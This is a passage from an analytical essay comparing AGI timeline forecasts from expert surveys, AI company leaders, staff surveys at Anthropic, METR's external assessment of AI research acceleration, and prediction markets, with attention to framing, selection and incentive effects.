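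Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed little sign of anchoring. Panellists expected only 28% of votes to go to the slow scenario, so most of them apparently didn't regard it as a high bar. Bouchard responded that you can't detect an effect of wording by asking only one version of a question. If 95% had chosen "slow", someone could equally have said that the framing hadn't influenced the panellists. AI Impacts wouldn't have found the gap between tasks and occupations if it had asked only about tasks. Bouchard is right, but this shows only that anchoring is possible, not that it happened or which way it pushed the answers.

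Murphy accepted that framing affects surveys and said that LEAP includes tests of both framing and the elicitation environment, with results to follow. The most useful test for this question would split the panel randomly into three equal groups. The first would see the original scenarios, the second would see those plus one in which AI stays at its 2025 level, and the third would see no scenarios. All three would then forecast the same measurable milestones. If the first two groups gave similar forecasts, leaving out the 2025-level scenario probably did little harm.

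## Why do public statements give earlier dates than surveys?

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it comes this century. According to a summary by Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, more than twenty years earlier.

The gap has four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true. People who expect advanced AI soon may be more likely to say so in public. Surveys may miss the experts with the earliest dates. Company leaders may gain from forecasting fast progress, and they may know things that outsiders don't.

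### What four company leaders forecast

Murphy and colleagues quote these statements, among others:

| Leader | Date of statement | What will arrive | By when | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no definition in the quoted remark | The end of President Trump's second term, in January 2029 | "I think", "probably" |
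| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | "Increasingly likely" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | "~100%" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" | Five to ten years, "possibly the lower end" | "Sort of", "maybe" |

These statements are more than a year old, and the four may have changed their minds since. They also disagreed more at the time than the summary of 2026–2029 suggests. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years from August 2025 means 2030 to 2035, which is entirely outside that range.

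Qualifications also get lost when other people repeat a forecast. Murphy and colleagues report that Amodei said AI *could* raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but a few lines later they list this among the things he "predicts". If careful researchers drop a "could", headline writers probably do so often, and part of the gap may come from how leaders' forecasts are repeated.

The leaders and the survey respondents were also forecasting different events. Amodei described only what AI will be able to do, whereas LEAP's AGI must also be on sale at a limited cost, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. Those conditions could easily add a few years, but twenty seems unlikely. Amodei's target may also be harder in one respect, because "almost all things" could include physical work, which LEAP leaves out.

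Comparing a leader's best guess with an expert's cautious one doesn't explain the gap either. Altman's "probably" implies a better than even chance of AGI by January 2029. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, and an 80% chance that it does. If we treat those medians as one person's views, as before, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. So the typical expert thinks AGI probably won't exist by 2039, ten years after Altman's date.

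In their 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues illustrated the gap with the panel's 23% for "rapid" progress, the figure they had mislabelled as a probability. According to titotal, LEAP's organisers maintained that this mistake did not affect their main findings. They seem to be right about this finding, because answers to the later question about AGI show the same gap and don't depend on the 23%.

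### Who volunteers a date?

AI Impacts tried to measure the difference between surveys and voluntary statements by comparing several surveys with predictions by similar groups of people in a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The surveys' median dates for human-level AI were roughly a decade later.

This figure is very uncertain. AI Impacts calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and did not try to control for most variables. In different places, it gives the gap as roughly a decade, zero to two decades, and less than a decade. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made a similar comparison and also found that surveys gave later dates. But all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the public statements came from recent decades, so the two groups of forecasters had seen very different technology.

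AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates would reach the public more often, even if everybody is honest. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to worry than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers are more eager to print what they write. People also tend to say things they think others don't already believe. This should bring out unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones, so by itself it would make public forecasts more extreme but not earlier on average.

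Record-keeping can add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for human in conversation. An early version of MIRI's dataset included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also contained several predictions of 70 years from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and it included only those who chose "within 70 years". If the question had said 40 years, the same group would have appeared to predict 40 years.

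Sometimes predictions are missing from public statements because nobody wrote them down. Suppose ten people expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040 and so on up to 2075, and each writes a book about life in 2050. The five who expect AGI by 2050 will mention it, and the other five will write about something else. A reader who collects the dates will find a median of 2040, but the median for all ten authors is about 2052. The gap is about 12 years, even though nobody skewed a forecast or declined to answer a question.

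Such effects explain why someone who follows the news sees more early dates than late ones. They explain less convincingly what Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis said, because journalists ask people in their positions for dates whether or not they volunteer one. For these four, the important selection probably happened years earlier, when they co-founded AI companies. AI Impacts notes that people are more likely to join a field if they are optimistic about its progress, and this should apply most strongly to founders. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have had little reason to start a company to build it, and would have struggled to find investors. These four would therefore probably give earlier dates than most researchers even in an anonymous survey.

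The choice of leaders to quote may matter too. Murphy and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia as leading AI companies, but they quote no forecasts from the heads of Meta or Nvidia. The comparison doesn't show whether those two had given later dates or none.

### Who answers a survey?

AI Impacts argues that surveys should be much less affected by this kind of selection, because answering takes little effort, people decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and a larger share respond to a survey than volunteer a forecast in public. These are reasonable points, but people's views can still affect whether they reply. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism were more likely than others to reply, and staff of top AI labs were less likely.

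Most of the people LEAP hoped to recruit are also missing from its panel. Its full list had about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7%) appear in its table of participants. The share was about 11% for policy specialists, 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists, and only 3.5% for people in the AI industry. LEAP also recruited people through referrals, which helped bring its panel to 339 experts.

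LEAP corrects for the known differences by reweighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Lab staff should be 18% of the panel but are only 8%, so each counts 18/8 = 2.25 times. People with ties to effective altruism should be 14% but are 28%, so each counts 14/28 = 0.5 times. Someone may belong to both groups, and correcting one share changes the other, so the organisers use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time and repeats until all the shares are close to their targets. They also do this for age, experience, gender, continent and education. After reweighting, lab staff made up 16% of the panel and people with ties to effective altruism 12%.

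A rough calculation can limit how much the shortage of lab staff could matter. If LEAP had recruited enough of them to bring their share of the panel to 18%, the new recruits would make up about 11% of the enlarged panel. Even if every recruit expected AGI before 2030, the new median would be the date at the 44th percentile of the original panel's answers, instead of the 50th. That would not bring the median down from 2050 to anywhere near 2029 unless the experts near the middle of the panel disagree enormously.

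This limit accounts only for the shortage of one group, and reweighting can't correct for traits that LEAP doesn't record. A lab researcher who has 45 minutes a month for forecasting may differ from a colleague who is working through the weekend because a new model is going well. With 93% of LEAP's list missing, such differences could be large. Weighting a small group heavily also makes the result depend on a few people's answers.

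An older survey shows that the mix of respondents can strongly affect a published date. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be an even chance that AI could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

| Group | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 |
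| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 2050 |

The median of all 170 answers was 2040, the same as the median for people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eight to ten years earlier than for any other group. These attendees made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, probably because they had just been to events that Müller and Bostrom helped to organise. Quoting 2040 as the view of AI experts therefore gives heavy weight to people who chose to attend a conference about AGI.

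A more recent survey shows a larger effect. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees in which year the chance of AGI would reach 50%. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033, 17 years earlier than LEAP's, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. This definition is easier to meet than LEAP's in that it doesn't require anyone to sell the system, but harder in that it includes physical jobs. Several attendees wrote that including physical jobs had made their dates later.

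The respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, and people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of preventing its dangers. Many of the respondents also know one another, and some had read the event's agenda and recommended essays before they answered. The early median is therefore poor evidence of what AI experts in general think. But it shows that a survey can produce dates nearly as early as the company leaders', without the publicity of an interview, if the respondents share the leaders' outlook.

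Even among this survey's respondents, only 22% gave AGI an even chance by 2030. Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 would have been unremarkable among them, but Amodei's 2026 or 2027 would have been at the very early end, since the earliest answer was 2027. Some of this difference may come from how AGI was defined, and the rest must come from something that separates company leaders from other people who think AGI is near.

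### What is an early date worth to a company?

Investors care about dates because they value early profits more than late ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of profit in 2028 is worth 83 cents in 2026, and a dollar in 2050 is worth 10 cents. A company that persuades investors to expect AGI in two years instead of 24 can raise far more money.

Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

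Early dates can also help with recruitment, because an engineer who believes the decisive work will happen in the next three years has a reason to join now. Early dates can help influence policy too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. An official who believes this will give the company's requests more urgent attention than one who expects the same thing in 2050.

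But frightening people also has drawbacks, and companies sometimes say things that seem to go against their interests. On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In June, Anthropic had written that AI able to design its own successors could arrive within two years, and that the world should have the option of pausing AI development.

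Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such warnings are sincere. Long Yue reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that critics saw the June statement as marketing or as an attempt to bring in regulation that would hold back competitors, while others thought the company meant it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that an AI lab is often not a single actor, because it contains marketers, lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who really are worried about the future. All of these people may have shaped a forecast from such a company.

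The same company may emphasise different things to different audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the first version of Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October, and concluded that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. On Mowshowitz's reading, though, the company was not at all modest about AI progress. Its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it is what you would expect if the company were adjusting its tone for investors, who want growth and are put off by talk of catastrophe.

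If the need for money led people to give early dates, leaders who depend on outside investors should give earlier dates than those who don't. Hassabis, who has less need to impress investors because Google owns his lab, gave the latest date of the four. That fits the explanation, but four people are far too few to establish a pattern, and Hassabis may have different views about the technology.

The motive can also affect what people sincerely believe. Founders who have spent years telling investors that AGI is close could, through repetition, come to believe it more firmly than the evidence supports. An anonymous survey would remove deliberate exaggeration, but these founders would give the same date they give in public.

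### Do company leaders know something that outsiders don't?

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, and some of that information is clearly important. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster.

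Seeing inside information seems to move outsiders towards the companies' view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, but gives no figures on how many or by how much. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The change in their forecasts suggests that these people had lacked some relevant information.

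Another example is the internal data OpenAI released that November on the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff could have seen this acceleration as it happened, but LEAP's panellists, who gave their median of 2050 in April and May, could not have seen these numbers.

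However, this doesn't explain the early dates in the table, because the leaders gave them between December 2024 and August 2025, before the acceleration began. Cotra and colleagues place its start in February 2026, and METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with a slower period from March 2024 to October 2025. The leaders may have had other good evidence, such as early research results or plans for larger training runs. The new data do suggest that the experts' forecast of 2050 was already somewhat out of date by the end of 2026.

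In LEAP's first three surveys, employees of AI companies did not give earlier dates than other experts, as would be expected if inside information were the main reason for the early dates in public statements. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another on questions about AI progress. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20, and no sign that industry staff were systematically more optimistic.

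This is weak evidence against the information explanation. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for the five leading companies, and an ordinary employee may know much less than the chief executive. Some panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, which removes the answers that would test this explanation.

Some of the experts had heard the leaders' forecasts and rejected them. One wrote in LEAP's survey that changing major systems takes longer than four or five years. Another argued that as AI speeds up most of the economy, the parts it can't speed up will hold back everything else, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal costs more when there is more shipping. Others pointed to earlier forecasts by Amodei and Musk that they thought had failed. None of these objections depends on secret data, so sharing what the companies know would probably narrow the gap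 but not close it.

### Forecasts that lawyers have read

A chief executive who gives a wrong date in an interview risks some embarrassment, but investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in a share registration document. The legal protection that the United States gives to many companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's filings are therefore a useful check on whether the company expects the rapid progress it talks about in public.

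Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the first amendment to its filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the second, on 10 November 2026, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

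The company told investors, at some legal risk, that it expects AI to greatly speed up AI research. That makes it less likely that its executives' talk of rapid progress is only promotion. But its statement gives no date for AGI, and doubling the pace of research is a much smaller claim than Amodei's prediction of AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything. Companies also have a reason to include too many warnings in such documents, because a warning makes it harder for investors to argue later that the company misled them.

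The wording is also hard to prove wrong. The day before, Anthropic had published a technical report concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Outsiders couldn't check the determination without knowing what Anthropic expects from models that don't exist yet.

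An earlier document offers a rare comparison of one company's answers to the same question for two audiences. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

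Although 1.97 is less than 2, the public version would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In this case the public statement described *slower* progress than the private one, contrary to what you would expect if companies always exaggerated. This is probably because the two kinds of statement commit the company to different things. Forecasting AGI by 2027 in an interview excites investors and requires nothing of the speaker, but if a company says its research has already passed a safety threshold, people may ask what it plans to do about it. This is only one case, and it concerns the current speed of research rather than a future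 date, but it suggests that the direction of a company's bias can depend on the question.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which announced OpenAI's log-perplexity data, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) combines exact measurements with a very cautious forecast. He says that models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. He writes only that "we could conceivably see" an avalanche of advances in training methods as soon as 2027. He admits that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures matters more.

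"Could conceivably" is so vague that someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both write it, and nothing that happens in 2027 could prove the statement wrong. A newspaper could still report it as "OpenAI predicts breakthroughs in 2027", and people would then count it as another early forecast.

Pachocki's other numbers allow a more definite calculation. Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the recent pace of 0.156 a year, or about three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. These straight-line estimates are crude, especially as the faster pace rests on less than a year of data, and "transformative" is too vague to check. But the measurement is clear enough for a proper forecast. If Pachocki gave a probability that an OpenAI model will reach 0.70 by the end of June 2027, OpenAI could publish the result and anyone could calculate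 the Brier score.

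## What do interviews and surveys of company staff add?

An interviewer could have asked Pachocki what probability he meant by "could conceivably". A questionnaire can also include a question about probability, but only an interviewer can follow up on the answer.

If a researcher says that AGI will arrive in 2032, an interviewer can ask whether that includes physical work, and whether the system has to be on sale or only exist in a laboratory. The researcher may then move the date to 2040 without having changed their mind about the technology. Interviewers can also catch contradictions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the dates for automating every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, but different people gave the two dates, so nobody had to reconcile them. Someone who gave both in one conversation would probably notice the problem, or explain why it isn't one. Interviewers can also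 split up a question that is too broad. When the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024 about automating their own work, coding and debugging stood out as the parts that AI would speed up most, which is more useful than a single date for automating "AI research".

The disadvantage of an interview is that the interviewer knows who is speaking, even if the published version leaves out the expert's name. People tend to answer more agreeably on the telephone than on a web page. The expert can also guess from the interviewer's reactions what answer they expected. For example, "Are you sure?" may be only a request for clarification, but it can sound like doubt.

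Interviews can also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented some of the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some had probably heard a good argument for the first time, while others may have been polite to an interviewer who obviously cared about the subject. Alexander Kruel reduced the pressure to be polite in 2011 and 2012 by emailing questions to AI researchers, but he lost much of what makes a conversation useful.

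### Sixteen employees, before and after

Anthropic's staff provide a clearer record of answers before and after a conversation. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company decided in early 2026 whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model did so well on most of the company's tests that the tests no longer helped, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

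The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five of the 16 employees initially did not choose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then sent those five direct messages. Four of them ended up below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

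According to Anthropic, the employees had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Both explanations are plausible, and interviews are meant to clear up such misunderstandings. But an employee may also find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

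A bigger problem is that Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied high risk. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees really think a model could replace a researcher, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the form and give the wrong answer. Three of the four believers and three of the other twelve then say yes. If the company talks only to those six, it finds the three who said yes by mistake and reports a total of three, but it misses the believer who said no by mistake. The follow-up still helps in this example, since three is closer than six to the correct answer of four, but it can correct only mistaken yes answers. The company could avoid this by following up everyone, or a random selection of people regardless of their answers.

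The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, one of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line told employees that their answers were one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees therefore knew what their answers would help decide and what their employer expected.

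The answer options made the result even harder to interpret. The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 1% or at 45%, although a 45% chance of replacing a researcher within three months would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, such as months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

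### How much faster does AI make you?

Companies also ask staff how much AI helps them, and use the answers to judge whether AI is speeding up research. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a system card (a document about a model's abilities and safety) in which heavy users reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean above three. wunan did not believe the numbers because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

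The best-known evidence for this is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant. METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt the survey of 16 employees.

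Answers also depend heavily on what people think they are being asked. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the *value* of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Asked about value at different dates, respondents recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, gave 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The recalled figure is also an estimate, so it can't confirm that the trend is real.

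A personal speed-up also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Someone who does half of their work four times as fast, and the other half at the old speed, finishes everything only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's model Mythos would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. It says Anthropic should publish the precise estimates of key individuals, or drop such surveys if the company doesn't think they reveal much. It adds that a third party would ideally survey or interview employees, managers and leaders.

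Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* first asks for the employee's name, then asks how much they use their own employer's product. Names let researchers compare teams and follow the same people over time, but some employees may prefer not to report low use under their own name. An outside interviewer would help with this problem too.

### What 91% of staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic also asked its employees about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 US adults.

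| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
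| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The 91% is the share of staff who expect such a discovery, not the probability they give it. If every employee thought it 60% likely, nearly all of them might say they expected it. The question was also about what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

Staff and the public answered under different conditions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that staff from every department answered an internal poll over four days and that the organisers did not weight their answers. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned the public through an opt-in online panel, then weighted the results to match the US adult population. When it repeated the questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, a noticeable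 change in a month but small compared with the gap between the public and staff.

The public could answer "don't know", but staff could only give an opinion or skip the question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the published percentages leave them out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The gap therefore depends a little on how each survey treated people who had no opinion.

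Nonresponse could also have skewed the result. If half of the company had replied and only 60% of the rest expected such a discovery by 2030, the figure for all staff would be about 75%, still far above the public's. So the staff who answered would have to be very different from those who didn't for nonresponse to explain most of the gap.

Loyalty to the company is a more serious concern, because employees were answering their employer. However, Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. Employees who wanted to flatter their product would probably have rated its present abilities more highly too, although exaggeration there would have been easier to check. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which is an unflattering forecast for an AI company.

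Employees can be sincere and still share the same mistake. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article about how Amodei leads the company through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. If these give employees' errors a correlation of even 0.1, then by the formula for averages given earlier, 1,334 estimates are about as accurate as 10 independent ones.

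The survey also compares Anthropic employees with the general public, so it can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of being an AI expert. In LEAP, AI company staff did not systematically forecast faster progress than other experts. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to ask researchers elsewhere the same eight questions about AI's abilities, with the same rules on anonymity and "don't know" answers.

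### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came closer to the outside interviews that Redwood Research wanted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they reviewed employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

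An outsider with access to both a company's staff and its data can check one against the other. If researchers say that AI has doubled their speed but the models are improving no faster than before, the researchers have probably exaggerated, or a bottleneck elsewhere is cancelling the gain. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

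| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included in the analysis | 1.4 |

The last row could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

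Benchmark scores can't show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet produce major advances by itself in the central parts of model training, but that researchers saw early signs of this ability. Interviews are especially useful here because the people training the models may notice such signs before they affect any score, although these people are also the most likely to be excited by them.

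The figure of two comes partly from another survey, of METR's own team. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged it likely, so some presumably did not. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the parts that are hardest to assess.

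How far they can do so depends on METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Stock analysts face a similar problem when their employers want business from the companies the analysts assess. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

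In some ways METR's position had improved since the spring. When Anthropic reviewed the survey of 16 employees, it could have vetoed the whole publication, though it didn't veto or redact anything. By November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators without shares have one less incentive to please the company, but they still depend on it for continued access.

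### Two accounts of the same company

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, although Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Less than three months later, METR put the speedup at about twofold.

Anthropic's August statement and METR's November estimate could both have been correct. Anthropic was describing how much AI speeds up its research, whereas METR's headline figure covers faster progress from any cause. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is still below 2. METR also had three more months of data, and AI may have become more helpful in that time.

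METR objected mainly to the confidence of the public wording, which left out the doubts in the private version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wide ranges in METR's own estimates show that the difference between the private indicator's 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. But the public version put the company on the safer side of a threshold that METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed.

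In both the August report and the survey of 16 employees, Anthropic collected evidence that included some worrying answers, then published a summary that sounded more reassuring than the evidence. The company may not have intended this. Turning uncertain answers into a yes or no loses information, and staff who write a safety report may honestly think that a central estimate just below 2 means "no". But whatever the company intended, readers who saw only the summaries would have been too confident.

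These two cases can't establish how often companies do this. They also can't show that an outside evaluator is more accurate, since nobody knows the true rate of acceleration and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. In a better test, each time the company issued a risk report, it and METR would estimate the same quantity before seeing each other's answer, then publish both estimates. The quantity would need to be something they could measure later, such as the company's benchmark scores six months on. After several reports, anyone could check whether the company's estimates were consistently lower than METR's and whose were closer to the measured results.

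## Do prediction markets get around these pressures?

Traders on a prediction market lose money if their estimates are wrong, unlike staff at Anthropic or METR. This gives traders a reason to act on what they believe even when an employer or an audience would prefer something else. The incentive works much better for forecasting the release date of the next model than for forecasting the arrival of AGI.

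### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. According to Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a price of 14 cents for a "Yes" share means that traders see a 14% chance. For someone who puts the chance at 30%, a Yes share is worth 30 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 14 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 5% expects to profit by buying "No" shares at 86 cents, which pushes the Yes price down.

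Posturing therefore costs money. Suppose an executive believes the chance is 14% but wants the public to see 40%. Buying 10,000 Yes shares at an average of 27 cents costs $2,700, and the executive expects them to pay $1,400 on average, for a loss of $1,300. A panellist loses nothing by saying "40%" on stage. But $1,300 is a cheap advertisement for a company, and the purchase will distort the price unless other traders are willing to bet enough against the executive.

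Even without manipulation, the price may not equal the average trader's belief. The economist Charles Manski gave an example in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). Traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and spend everything. At a price of *p* dollars, a dollar buys 1/*p* Yes shares or 1/(1 − *p*) No shares. Each Yes share needs a matching No share, so if a fraction *f* of traders buy Yes,

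*f* / *p* = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *p*)

which gives *f* = *p*. A price of 14 cents then means only that 14% of traders put the chance above 14% and the rest put it below. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

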